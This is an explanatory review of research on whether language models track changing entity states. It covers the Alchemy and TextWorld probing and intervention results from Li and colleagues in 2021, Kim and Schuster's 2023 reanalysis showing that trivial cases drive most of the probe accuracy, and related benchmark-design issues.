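# Testing whether language models track changing states: entity tracking tasks designed to rule out surface shortcuts

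## What an entity tracking test asks, and how a model can pass without tracking

Entity tracking is the ability to work out from a text what is true of the things it describes after a series of changes. A test of entity tracking consists of a description of a small world, a series of changes to it, and a question about the result. For example, the text might describe a key in one box and a cup in another, and then the key being moved. The question is what the first box now contains. Since 2021 researchers have given such tests to language models, mainly to learn whether the models keep some record of the situation a text describes or rely on patterns in its wording.

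Good entity tracking tests have proved hard to write. A model can score well without tracking any changes, because in many items nobody touched the box in question or one word reveals the answer. Much of the research has gone into finding these flaws in earlier tests and removing them from later ones.

### Entities, states and operations

An entity is a thing described in the text whose condition can change, such as a box, a beaker or a key. Its state is whatever is true of it at a given point in the text. In the simulated world of *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015), for example, objects had locations, sizes and colours, and characters could be hungry. An operation is a sentence that changes the state. The boxes task, a 2023 test that much of the later work uses, has three kinds of operation. Put adds a new object to a box, Remove takes an object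 out, and Move transfers an object from one box to another (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*).

A little notation makes the task exact. Let s(b) be the set of objects in box b. The operation "Move x from a to b" replaces s with a new state s′, where

- s′(a) = s(a) without x,
- s′(b) = s(b) with x added,
- s′(c) = s(c) for every other box c.

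If the opening description gives the state s₀ and the operations o₁ to oₙ follow, the final state is sₙ = oₙ(…o₂(o₁(s₀))…), and the right answer about box b is sₙ(b). The line about "every other box" causes considerable trouble later, because one operation changes at most two boxes, so when there are many boxes, most of them stay as they were.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, separate tracking from two other skills needed to read ordinary text. A reader of a recipe has to notice that "a bowl" introduces something new, and realise that "a light batter" and "the final batter" are the same batter, before they can follow what happens to it. Numbered boxes remove most of the difficulty of those two skills, which is one reason the tests look so artificial.

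### Where the idea comes from

Linguists took up this problem long before language models existed. In *Discourse Referents* (1969), Lauri Karttunen imagined a machine that reads a text and stores its content to answer questions later. He argued that the machine would have to keep a file on every individual in the text and record there whatever the text said about it. He asked when the machine should open a new file. "It is black" can follow "Bill has a car" but not "Bill doesn't have a car", although both sentences contain the words "a car". Karttunen used the term "discourse referent" for what a later "it" or "the car" can refer to. A discourse referent need not exist in the world. "Bill saw a unicorn" also introduces one, and the next sentence can describe the unicorn's gold mane.

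Hans Kamp and Irene Heim built theories of meaning around this idea in the early 1980s. In *Arguing About Dynamic Meaning*, Stokhof (2020) traces the discourse referents in their work back to Karttunen. Heim's version uses file cards. Her rule is to start a new card for an indefinite phrase such as "a car" and to update an old card for a definite one such as "the car" (quoted in Fraurud, 1990, *Definiteness and the Processing of Noun Phrases in Natural Discourse*).

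Both theories belong to dynamic semantics, which treats a sentence as an instruction to update what the listener already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) compares this with the way a computer runs a program. On a machine with three registers, x = 12, y = 117 and z = 3, the program "z = x; x = y; y = z" swaps the values of x and y and loses the old value of z. Running the same three statements in reverse order leaves all three registers holding 3. The effect of each statement depends on the state before it, so finding the final values requires applying the statements in order.

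*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) applied this framework to language models. Its opening example is a room with a chest that contains only a key. The sentence "You pick up the key" doesn't mention the chest, but the chest is now empty, so a story in which you then take an apple out of it makes no sense. The reader has to infer that the chest is empty from the event and what came before.

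Cases like this bear on the debate over whether language models represent meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language, with no access to the world it describes, cannot learn meaning. Li and colleagues offered their study as an empirical reply. If a model trained only on text represents that the chest is empty, it has learned something about situations as well as words, at least in a narrow sense. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) similarly uses entity tracking to make the vague question of "genuine" understanding testable.

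Kim and Schuster add that tracking suits this debate because the ability should not depend on the form of the text. Someone who can track entities should be able to do it whether the text is about beakers or recipes, and whatever the sentence structure. A test of tracking is therefore only good if the form of the text doesn't predict the answer, and most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

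Computers answered questions about changing worlds well before this. Terry Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) described a system that conversed in typed English about a set of toy blocks, moved them on command and answered questions about where they were. Winograd had written the program's record of the blocks himself, so no test was needed to show that it had one.

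For systems that learn from examples, the question is open, and the bAbI tasks of Weston and colleagues are an early attempt to break it into parts. There are twenty kinds of question about characters who walk around and carry things. A simulation in the style of a text adventure generates both the stories and the answers. In a typical three-sentence story, John is in the playground, he picks up a football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. To work out that the football is in the playground, a system has to combine the first two sentences and ignore the third. Other bAbI items are easier. If Mary went to the bathroom and then travelled to the office, the last sentence about her is enough to answer "Where is Mary?" Weston and colleagues deliberately made this the easiest task. But the training and test stories also came from the same simulation, with a vocabulary of about 150 words, so a system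 has plenty of opportunity to learn patterns specific to the simulation.

### Looking inside a language model

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To produce text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. An experimenter can therefore test entity tracking by ending a passage with "Box 1 contains the" and checking how the model continues it, or by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a right and a wrong continuation. The model is trained only on text, and nobody gives it a list of what is in each box.

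To make a prediction, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers, using the lists for other tokens. These numbers, called activations, depend on the text, while the model's parameters are fixed after training. If the model keeps any record of what is in Box 1 as it processes a story, that record must be in the activations.

A probe is a tool for finding such a record. The experimenter runs the model on many texts for which the true states are known, saves the activations at a chosen token, and trains a small classifier to predict a fact from them, such as whether the key is in Box 1. The experimenter then tests the classifier on new texts. The simplest probe is linear. It takes the activations h, computes a weighted sum w·h + b, and answers "yes" if the result is above zero. Training the probe means finding the weights w and the constant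 b, while the language model stays unchanged. Researchers keep probes simple because the activations also carry information about the words of the text, and a powerful classifier might work out the contents of the box from those words by itself. Its success would then not be evidence that the model had recorded the contents.

Even a simple probe only establishes that information is present in a model's activations, not that the model uses it to predict the next token. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, you might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word or do anything with it.

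To find out whether the model uses the information, the experimenter has to interfere. An intervention changes some of the activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner explain a common variety, activation patching, in three steps:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is", which leads to "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", which leads to "Berlin".
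3. Run the Germany sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the France sentence.

If the prediction now shifts from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information that the model uses. Researchers can do the same with boxes by taking activations from a story in which the key has moved and copying them into a story in which it hasn't.

According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories hold that an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way that fits the task, and can be wrong. Probes test only the first of these conditions.

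Neither method rules out shortcuts on its own, though. A probe that decodes "the key is in Box 1" from a model may have found an up-to-date record, or it may have found a trace of the opening sentence that is still true. An intervention can show that the model relies on that trace, but this doesn't show that the model would update it if the key moved. With either method, how much researchers can conclude depends on the test items they choose.

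### Three boxes and four rules

Here is a complete test item:

> Box 1 contains the key. Box 2 contains the cup. Box 3 contains the coin. Move the cup from Box 2 to Box 1. Move the key from Box 1 to Box 3.

After the cup moves, Box 1 holds the key and the cup, Box 2 is empty, and Box 3 still holds the coin. After the key moves, Box 1 holds only the cup, and Box 3 holds the coin and the key.

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on many test items without combining the operations in order. The table compares the true contents with the output of three such rules.

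| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contents | cup | nothing | coin and key |
| Copy the opening description | key | cup | coin |
| List every object that shares a sentence with the box | key and cup | cup | coin and key |
| Take the object in the last sentence that names the box | key | cup | key |

Copying the opening description fails on every box, because every box has changed. Listing every object that shares a sentence with the box gives the right answer for Box 3, where things have only arrived, but fails for Box 1. "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 3" contains both "key" and "Box 1", and the rule doesn't distinguish an object that leaves a box from one that enters it. Tang and colleagues likewise point out that a model would not succeed at the boxes task by copying every object it found near a box number. Kim and Schuster used a random version of this rule as a baseline,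 picking up to three objects from those that appear in the same clauses as the box. Taking the object from the last sentence does worst on Box 1, where it gives the object that has just left.

The three shortcut rules give only one correct answer out of nine here, but adding boxes that never change would raise their scores without making them any better at tracking. If the story had four more boxes that were left untouched, all three rules would be right about each of them. Copying the opening description would go from none out of three to four out of seven, and listing every object would go from one out of three to five out of seven, or 71%.

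It therefore helps to sort test items before counting them. An item is trivial if the opening description alone, or a single telling word, is enough to answer it, and non-trivial if the reader must combine the opening description with at least one operation. The four untouched boxes are trivial cases. Box 3 is non-trivial, but listing every object still gets it right, so an item can be non-trivial and still allow a shortcut.

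Another rule, the last-mention rule, starts from the objects instead of the boxes. It places each object wherever the last sentence naming it put it. The last sentence about the cup puts it in Box 1, the last sentence about the key puts it in Box 3, and the coin has been in Box 3 all along, so the rule gets a perfect score. This is arguably a sound method and not a trick, since it works whenever every operation names the objects it affects. But it never updates a state, and even the order of the two moves doesn't matter here, because they involve different objects. The rule fails when an operation doesn't name the objects it moves. If the story ended with "Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 2", the rule would still place the coin and the key in Box 3, though both are now in Box 2.

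### Other ways to get the answer

The remaining shortcuts depend less on where the names appear in the story.

- A telling word can settle the answer alone: after "Drain the fourth beaker", the fourth beaker is empty, whatever was in it before.
- The most common answer in the training data will be right fairly often if, say, a third of all beakers end up empty.
- A model can remember a template from its training examples and fill the slots with new names, if a test story has the same layout as a story it has already seen.
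- Ordinary text creates expectations, and a model that has processed thousands of recipes may place the eggs in a bowl without consulting the story.

Drożdż and Heilbron check for expectations of the last kind by replacing familiar objects with made-up words and with objects that don't belong in the scene. An object that has just come up may also be easier to recall than one from the start of a long story, so they vary how far back in the story the object in question appears.

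The probe can use some of these shortcuts too. It learns from labelled examples, so it can learn that beakers are often empty even if the activations don't help. Researchers usually check for this by calculating what a shortcut would score by itself and comparing scores. Li and colleagues did this in 2021 for two rules, one that always gives the most frequent final state and one that assumes nothing has changed.

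## Decoding the states of beakers and text-adventure objects, 2021

Li and colleagues used those two rules as baselines in a study of two small language models, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). They wanted to know whether the models' activations contain the current state of each thing in a text, and whether the models use that information to write the next sentence.

Both models have an encoder, which turns the input text into activations, and a decoder, which uses those activations to write the output. Li and colleagues probed the encoder's output, where each token's activations can draw on the whole input, including later sentences. The tokens of an opening description can therefore carry information about what happens afterwards. Andreas (2024) notes in a recorded lecture, *Language Models as World Models*, that this isn't possible in most later language models, which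 process text strictly from left to right.

### Beakers and games

Alchemy, one of the study's two data sets, has seven beakers. Each holds up to four units of coloured liquid, which can be poured into another beaker, drained or mixed, according to Stanford NLP's *SCONE Sequential CONtext-dependent Execution dataset*. Alchemy is one of three data sets in SCONE, which Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016) originally made in *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections* to train a program to turn instructions into actions when its only feedback was the final state of the world.

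To make Alchemy, Long and colleagues started from a random arrangement of beakers and had a program choose five valid actions in a row. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe each change in their own words. The program was more likely to choose beakers and actions it had just used, which encouraged workers to write instructions like "mix" or "throw the rest out" without naming the beaker. A reader has to use the previous instructions to work out which beaker they mean.

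Li and colleagues used 3,657 of these sequences for training and 245 for evaluation. They began each one with a description of the opening state in a fixed form ("the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 2 red", and so on). They then fine-tuned models already trained on ordinary text, training them further to predict the next instruction from the description and the instructions so far.

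The models never received the later states during this training. Andreas argues that tracking them would still improve the models' predictions, because every instruction is possible to carry out. No instruction involves emptying an empty beaker or pouring in so much liquid that a beaker overflows, so a model that tracks the contents can rule out such instructions.

The other data set comes from *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), which generates text-adventure games for training software agents that play by typing commands. The program stores the state of a game as a list of facts, such as in(apple, fridge) and open(fridge). Each action has a rule that specifies which facts it requires, removes and adds. To take the apple, the player must be in the same room as the fridge, and the fridge must be open with the apple inside. When the player takes it, the program deletes in(apple,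 fridge) and adds the fact that the apple is in the player's inventory. Templates turn the facts into prose, so the program always has an exact record of the world that the prose describes.

Li and colleagues generated 4,000 playthroughs of 79 worlds for training and 500 playthroughs of 9 worlds for evaluation. The rooms had the same layout in every world, but the objects varied. One simulated player always made the right moves, and two others mixed right moves with random ones. Each playthrough opens with a description of the player's room and continues with commands and the game's responses. The models learned to predict both the commands and the responses.

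A TextWorld player sees only one room at a time, so someone who has never entered the kitchen can't tell what is in the fridge. A player who has seen many similar games might still guess correctly, which makes it hard to write rules for what counts as known. Li and colleagues instead trained a separate BART model to predict the facts from the text and labelled a fact "unknown" when this model was not confident, so the TextWorld labels depend partly on a language model's predictions.

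### How the probe works

The probe judges one proposition at a time. Suppose the text declares that the third beaker has 4 units of blue, and a later instruction drains 2 of them. "The third beaker has 2 blue" is now true, and "the third beaker has 4 blue" is false. The probe reaches its verdict in three steps:

1. The language model's own encoder processes the proposition as a short sentence. The average of the activations over its tokens is a vector e.
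2. The encoder processes the story, and the probe averages the activations at the tokens that mention the entity into a vector h. In Alchemy these are the eight tokens of the beaker's opening declaration, including the comma. In TextWorld they are all mentions of the object, or of both objects if the proposition is about a relation such as the key being in the chest.
3. A linear classifier combines e and h into a score.

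In Alchemy the score of a proposition is

score = e · (W h + b),

where training adjusts only the matrix W and the constant vector b. A beaker can be in only one state at a time, so the probe labels the proposition with the highest score true and all the others false. In effect, W has to turn the activations for the third beaker into something that resembles the encoding of the right sentence about it.

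TextWorld needs three possible labels. The classifier there has a separate matrix and constant for each of "true", "false" and "unknown", and computes

score(label) = e · W(label) h + b(label).

The label with the highest score wins.

In Alchemy, the probe predicts a beaker's final contents from the encoder's representations of the words that describe its opening contents. This is a demanding test when the beaker has changed, because those words describe contents it no longer has. If the probe is still correct, the encoder must have added information from later in the text. The test is easy for an untouched beaker, since the words already state the answer.

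The probe also depends heavily on the proposition being written as a sentence. When Li and colleagues replaced the sentences with numerical codes for the beaker's position and the amount of each colour, the share of beakers that the probe got right with BART fell from 75.0% to 45.7%.

### Scores and baselines

Li and colleagues report two scores. The entity score is the percentage of entities for which the probe labels every proposition correctly. The whole-state score is the percentage of texts for which it labels every proposition about every entity correctly, so an error about one of the seven beakers makes the whole state count as wrong. In TextWorld, the entity score also counts pairs of objects.

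| | Alchemy: entities | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| BART without fine-tuning | 69.3% | 1.1% | 91.1% | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
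| No change (copy-the-start rule) | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

T5's two Alchemy scores are closer than they look. A probe with an independent 75.5% chance of being right about each of seven beakers would get all seven right about 14% of the time.

Li and colleagues discuss the baselines mainly in terms of whole states, where T5 scores 14.3% and the copy-the-start rule scores zero. Every text contains at least one instruction, and every instruction changes at least one beaker, so copying the opening state practically always gets something wrong. The entity scores are a better guide to how much the probe adds. Copying the opening state is right for 62.7% of beakers, because the instructions leave most beakers unchanged, and T5 scores 12.8 points higher.

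The network with random weights is a check on the probe. It has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input words, so a probe can learn to read the opening contents from them. Its entity score in Alchemy is 64.9%, about the same as copying the opening state. The trained models score clearly higher, which is evidence that the probe isn't working out the states by itself.

In TextWorld, the best simple rule is to give each entity's most frequent final state, which is right for 81.8% of entities. It probably does this well because the layout never varies and many pairs of objects never interact. The probe on T5 is still much more accurate, at 96.9%.

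Most of the probe's success seems to come from the original training on ordinary text. Without any fine-tuning on beakers, T5 loses only 1.4 points on Alchemy entities, while a model fine-tuned without that original training does no better than the copy-the-start rule. The evidence is weaker for whole states, where T5 drops from 14.3% to 4.3% without fine-tuning.

The appendix's error analysis of BART is more informative than the overall scores. The probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers that ended as they began and 44.6% of the beakers that changed. The copy-the-start rule would get every changed beaker wrong, so the probe picks up a good deal of change, but it still gets nearly half of the changed beakers wrong.

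The error rate also rose with the number of instructions, from 11.3% of beakers after one instruction to 33.4% after four. Of the probe's wrong answers, 36.8% were the beaker's opening state and the other 63.2% were "empty". One would expect these errors from a probe that relies on the opening description and on how often beakers end up empty.

Some of these errors may come from the probe rather than the model. Li and colleagues also trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from the same activations. It got 53.5% of whole states in Alchemy right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. The same method scored 0% on a network with random weights. They take this as a sign that the activations hold some information about states in a form that a linear classifier can't extract. But a full decoder could do part of the tracking itself, so its higher score is weaker evidence that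 the model tracks states.

In TextWorld, the probe's errors were concentrated in relations between places. It misjudged 11.8% of propositions such as the kitchen being east of the bedroom, even though the layout was the same in every world, but only 0.04% of propositions that something was open. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the text presents these facts differently. A single command is enough to show that the key is in the drawer, but working out where the kitchen is requires combining "go east" with an earlier mention of the bedroom, which may be many turns back.

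### Where in the text the state was readable

The Alchemy probe averages over a beaker's whole opening declaration. To find out which words matter, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each token, and also tried to read a beaker's state from the declarations of other beakers. They reported the entity score for each token in slides presented in June 2021. The colour word scored highest, at 74.3% for BART and 67.9% for T5. For BART, probing that one token worked almost as well as averaging over all eight. The word "has" scored 58.5% for BART and 64.8% for T5. Tokens from another beaker's declaration mostly scored between 32% and 45%, not far above the 32.4% for always giving the most frequent state.

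A beaker's state can be read from its own declaration but hardly at all from those of its neighbours. Li and colleagues compare this to Heim's file cards, with the activations at each mention of an object acting as its card. The comparison is reasonable, but the colour word in the declaration also gives the beaker's initial contents, so a probe that recovered only those would do well there too. The test therefore shows where the information is, but not how much of it reflects later changes.

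The same idea works much less well in TextWorld. Li and colleagues tried to read each object's state from mentions of a different, randomly chosen object, for example by looking for facts about the chest in mentions of the old key. This should have failed if the model stored each object's state only in mentions of that object.

| | Entities, right object | Entities, wrong object | Whole states, right object | Whole states, wrong object |
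|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 94.6% | 93.2% | 53.8% | 50.4% |
| BART | 91.3% | 88.9% | 50.2% | 50.2% |

Using the wrong object lowered the score by at most about three points, and didn't lower it at all for BART's whole states. Li and colleagues conclude that how local the information is depends on the model and the data. The result has at least two possible explanations. The encoder may spread the state of the whole room over all of its tokens, or many of the facts may be so predictable that the probe barely depends on the tokens. The high score of the most-frequent-state rule partly supports the second explanation, but that rule scores far below the probe on whole states, so predictability can't be the full explanation.

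Li and colleagues also compared decoding from different mentions of the same object. With T5, they recovered 58.6% of whole states from the last mention and 51.5% from the first, as one might expect if later mentions are closer to the latest events. Even the first mention gave far better results than any baseline.

### Mixing the encodings of two texts

Li and colleagues also ran an intervention to find out whether the models use this information. They used a version of Alchemy with instructions in fixed templates, so that a program could check whether the model's next instruction was possible given the beakers' states.

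The experiment began with two texts. Both open by saying that the first beaker has 2 units of green liquid, the second has 2 units of red, and the third has 1 unit of green. Text A then ends with "Drain 2 from first beaker", which empties the first beaker, and text B ends with "Drain 2 from second beaker", which empties the second. After text A it makes no sense to mix, drain or pour from the first beaker, and after text B the same is true of the second.

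Li and colleagues ran the encoder on both texts, then replaced text A's activations at the tokens declaring the second beaker's contents with those from text B. The words at those tokens are identical in both texts, so any resulting change in the model's output must come from something the encoder added to those tokens because of the drain instruction.

The mixed activations don't correspond to any text that the model received. But if they record the states of the beakers, the decoder should behave as though the first and second beakers were both empty. Li and colleagues measured how often T5's next instruction was possible in each situation:

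| Activations given to T5's decoder | Possible after text A | Possible after text B | Possible after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| Text B | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| Mixed | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

With the mixed activations, 75.4% of T5's instructions avoided both emptied beakers, about twice as many as with the activations from text A. For BART, the share rose from 20.4% and 16.1% with the unmixed activations to 57.7% with the mixed ones. This large effect shows that what the probe found influences the output.

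It is less clear what the pasted activations contain, because every drained beaker in this experiment ended up empty. An encoder that only marked the second beaker as "drained" would produce the same result as one that subtracted 2 from 2 and recorded that nothing was left. A partial drain, or a pour from one beaker into another, would have distinguished these possibilities better, because the model would have needed the new amount.

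A later test of the same kind of BART model was much less favourable. In *Baked-in State Probing*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) built 100 Alchemy examples and had the model choose the most probable next sentence from a list of candidates. The model chose a sentence that was possible given the beakers' contents in 48% of cases, compared with about 46% for random choice. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that the model either fails to capture the state or doesn't use it when it predicts the next sentence.

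This is hard to reconcile with the intervention, where BART's instructions after text A were possible 96.2% of the time. The models may have had an easier task there, because they were fine-tuned on the same kind of templated text and each text ended with one simple drain. If so, the intervention shows that a model can use its record of an emptied beaker in a very regular setting, but it gives little evidence of how much the model does so with instructions written by people.

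Toshniwal and colleagues also showed that a model of this size can do much better when it is trained to write out the current state of the beakers as well as the next instruction. BART trained this way got 92.2% of individual beakers and 57.8% of whole states right, and it chose a valid next sentence 70% of the time.

### Could shared words explain the results?

Li and colleagues considered whether lexical overlap between the story and the propositions could explain the probe's success. The encoding of "the third beaker has 4 blue" might resemble the encoding of the same words in the opening declaration. The probe could then succeed by matching words, even if the model had recorded nothing about the situation.

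Their answer for Alchemy compares the probe with the copy-the-start rule. A true proposition about a beaker repeats the opening declaration only if the beaker hasn't changed. A probe that relied on shared words would therefore do about as well as the rule, but the actual probe does better.

Li and colleagues point out that one action in TextWorld usually changes several facts but shares words with at most one of them. For example, "You close the chest" makes it true that the chest is closed and false that it is open, but the sentence shares words only with the proposition that the chest is closed. About half of the actions don't share words with any proposition. They conclude that lexical overlap "cannot fully explain probe performance in either domain".

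This seems right as a claim about the full explanation, but it leaves open how much of the Alchemy score shared words do explain, and they would be enough for 62.7% of the beakers. The argument also considers only one shortcut at a time. A probe could copy the opening state by default and answer "empty" whenever the encoder has linked a beaker to a word like "drain" or "throw out". It would beat the copy-the-start rule without adding or subtracting any amounts, and neither baseline measures how well this combination would score. Kim and Schuster examined this problem in their 2023 reanalysis.

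Andreas has since accepted much of this objection. In his 2024 lecture he said the activations probably accumulate what the text has said about each object and what follows from it. He noted that if the encoder only marks whether a beaker was the object of "empty", that is enough to predict fairly often whether the beaker is empty now. He added that the purely word-based rules his group had tried did quite well but were less accurate than the probe, which he took as slight evidence that the models do something more. He also doubted there is a sharp line between a very good model of how words relate and a simulation of the world they describe.

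Li and colleagues were fairly cautious about their 2021 results. They stressed that even at best, the probe recovered only a little over half of the whole states, in tasks that most people would find very simple. They said that the intervention linked the activations to the output "in only a very general sense", and that they didn't know whether errors in a model's text came from errors in its record of the state. Their worlds also contained only a handful of objects, far fewer than the situations in Bender and Koller's thought experiments about meaning, such as building a coconut catapult.

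## The 2023 reanalysis: how much of the decoding success came from easy cases

The 2021 study compared its probe with two simple rules, one at a time. In 2023, Kim and Schuster asked how much of the probe's score could come from several kinds of easy cases combined. Using model outputs shared by Belinda Li, they sorted the beakers by what had happened to each one. The probe did well on beakers that hadn't changed or had ended up empty, and it was almost always wrong about the rest.

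### Easy and hard beakers

One of their examples has three beakers. The first holds 1 unit of green liquid, the second 2 units of red, and the third 3 units of red. The instructions are "Pour the last red beaker into beaker 1" and "Mix".

- The second beaker still holds 2 units of red, so the opening description gives the answer.
- The third beaker is empty. Pouring everything out of a beaker leaves it empty, however much it held.
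- The first beaker holds 4 units of brown. To work this out, a reader has to add 3 units to 1, realise that "Mix" refers to the first beaker, and know that red and green make brown.

Kim and Schuster count the second and third beakers as trivial cases. Only the first tests whether a model can combine the opening description with the instructions.

Cases like the first beaker are rare in Alchemy. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, and the evaluation covers all seven after every instruction, including the first. As a result, 62.7% of the beakers had the same contents as at the start. Another 24.9% began with some liquid and ended up empty (32.4% were empty in total, including those that were also empty at the start). These two groups are the trivial cases and make up 87.6% of the total, leaving 12.4% non-trivial.

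Kim and Schuster then scored the probe separately on each group. Multiplying each score by the group's share of the data shows how much the group contributes to the overall result:

| | Share of beakers | Probe's accuracy | Contribution to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial cases | 87.6% | 86.8% | 76.0 points |
| Non-trivial cases | 12.4% | 3.1% | 0.4 points |
| All beakers | 100% | 76.4% | 76.4 points |

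The total is about one percentage point higher than the 75.5% that Li and colleagues reported for T5, a difference too small to affect the argument. Non-trivial cases contribute less than half a point to the total. If the evaluation set had 980 texts, or 6,860 beakers, as Toshniwal and colleagues report, then about 850 cases were non-trivial, and the probe got about 26 of them right.

These figures also explain an earlier result. In their error analysis of BART, Li and colleagues found that the probe was right about 55.4% of the beakers that changed, which looks like fair evidence of tracking. But two-thirds of those beakers ended up empty. If the 3.1% also holds for BART, the probe must have been right about roughly four-fifths of the emptied beakers and hardly any of the others. (Kim and Schuster don't specify which of the two models their split comes from, so this is an estimate.)

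BART's wrong answers are consistent with this. All of them were either "empty" or the beaker's initial state, and neither can be right in a non-trivial case. Toshniwal and colleagues count 210 possible states for a beaker, but the probe hardly ever chose any except these two.

### A simple rule that could beat the probe

A rule could call a beaker empty if the text says that someone emptied it, and otherwise copy its opening state. If it recognised every emptying, it would be right on both the unchanged beakers (62.7%) and the emptied ones (24.9%). It would then score 87.6%, 11 or 12 points better than the probe, without ever working out a new amount or colour.

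In practice the rule would score somewhat lower, because some instructions that empty a beaker are hard to recognise. "Drain the fourth beaker" is easy, but "throw out the orange beaker", an example from Toshniwal and colleagues, requires looking up which beaker is orange. "Drain 2 from the third beaker" empties the beaker only if it held exactly 2 units.

Kim and Schuster sorted the beakers by their final contents, not by the wording of the instructions, and they say only that the opening state can "often" be ignored when a beaker ends up empty. Some of the cases they counted as trivial therefore require combining the description with an instruction. The true share of Alchemy cases that require this is probably a little above 12.4%, and the probe presumably got some of the additional cases right.

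### TextWorld: facts that hardly depend on the story

Kim and Schuster object that many of the answers in the TextWorld result are predictable without reading the story. Some propositions, such as the chest drawer being in the bedroom, are true in every game, both in training and in evaluation, so a probe can learn to answer "true" whatever the player does. The answers to the other propositions are also very unevenly distributed. Kim and Schuster report that giving the most common answer from the training data, without using the story, is 88.5% accurate, compared with the probe's reported score of 96.9%.

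Li and colleagues' most-frequent-state rule, which also ignores the story, scored 81.8%. The two figures probably differ because the 2021 entity score requires every proposition about an entity to be right. A rule that gets two of an entity's three propositions right scores 67% if each proposition counts separately, but zero for the entity. Kim and Schuster call their figure an accuracy and don't mention grouping by entity, so they may have counted each proposition separately.

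If so, the probe's 96.9%, which is an entity score, should be compared with the like-for-like baseline of 81.8% rather than 88.5%, and its lead is 15.1 points instead of 8.4. The probe avoids about five-sixths of the rule's errors if the baseline is 81.8%, and nearly three-quarters if it is 88.5%. Predictable facts make the TextWorld score less impressive, but they don't account for all of it.

What the probe gained from the story could still be shallow. Li and colleagues give separate whole-state results for properties, such as being open or locked, and for relations, such as being in a drawer:

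| | All properties in a text correct | All relations in a text correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 94.5% | 49.6% |
| Most frequent final state | 33.4% | 24.8% |

The probe has by far its biggest advantage on properties, which a single command often determines. After "open the chest", the chest is open whether it was open or closed before. A probe could therefore beat the frequency rule by detecting the latest command about each object. Kim and Schuster separated trivial from non-trivial cases for Alchemy but not for TextWorld, so it is unclear how much of the probe's lead comes from commands like this.

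### What "drain" can and can't show

The intervention seemed to be the strongest evidence that the models represent the state, because it changed their output. After Li and colleagues inserted the activations for a drained beaker, the model's output was mostly consistent with that beaker being empty.

Kim and Schuster point out that the drain instruction always removed exactly the amount the beaker held. "The second beaker is empty" and "the word 'drain' was applied to the second beaker" were therefore true in the same texts, so the intervention can't distinguish them.

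A better test would start with 3 units in the beaker and drain 1. Three possible records then lead to different predictions:

- If the activations still contain only the opening state, the model should accept "drain 3" as the next instruction.
- If they contain a mark that means "drained, so empty", it should avoid taking anything out of the beaker.
- If they contain the new amount, it should accept "drain 2" but not "drain 3".

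Kim and Schuster likewise say that testing for a full record of the state would require more complex operations that don't reveal the final state.

The original intervention rules out plain copying of the opening description. The effect applied to the right beaker, so the encoder had linked the operation to the beaker it affected, even if it never computed how much liquid was left.

### Shared words, unchanged states and telling words

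Three explanations for the 2021 results are easy to confuse: lexical overlap between the input and the correct answer, an unchanged state, and a telling operation word. The original controls covered these to different degrees:

| Explanation | Example | Control in the 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The text and the correct proposition both contain "the third beaker has 4 blue" | Copy-the-start rule in Alchemy; a check of how many actions share words with propositions in TextWorld |
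| Unchanged state | No instruction affects the third beaker | Copy-the-start rule in both data sets |
| Telling operation word | "Drain the third beaker" | None |

In Alchemy, the copy-the-start rule controlled for both lexical overlap and unchanged states. T5 beat it by 12.8 points, which is good evidence that neither factor fully explains the decoding success.

This control misses telling words, because a word can predict the answer without resembling it. A check for lexical overlap doesn't connect "drain" with "empty", for example, even though one predicts the other. The rule that always gives the most frequent final state doesn't help either. It reflects how common empty beakers are, but it gives the same answer whether or not the beaker was drained. Emptied beakers make up 24.9% of the data, more than enough to account for the probe's entire lead over copying.

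### How far the criticism goes

The 3.1% is the score of one kind of Alchemy probe, which used only the tokens of a beaker's opening declaration. If the encoder stored the new contents somewhere else, perhaps at the instruction that changed them, the probe would have missed them. A model may also work out a beaker's contents only when it needs them. In newer models, Tang and colleagues could decode a box's contents at the end of a question about it, but not from the earlier sentences that described its changes. The Alchemy texts contained no questions about the beakers.

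A model can also fail a non-trivial case for reasons other than poor tracking. Kim and Schuster note that Alchemy requires counting and some knowledge of how colours mix, so a model could follow every pour and still get the final contents wrong. But none of BART's wrong answers were near misses, such as 3 units of brown instead of 4, which makes this explanation less plausible for BART.

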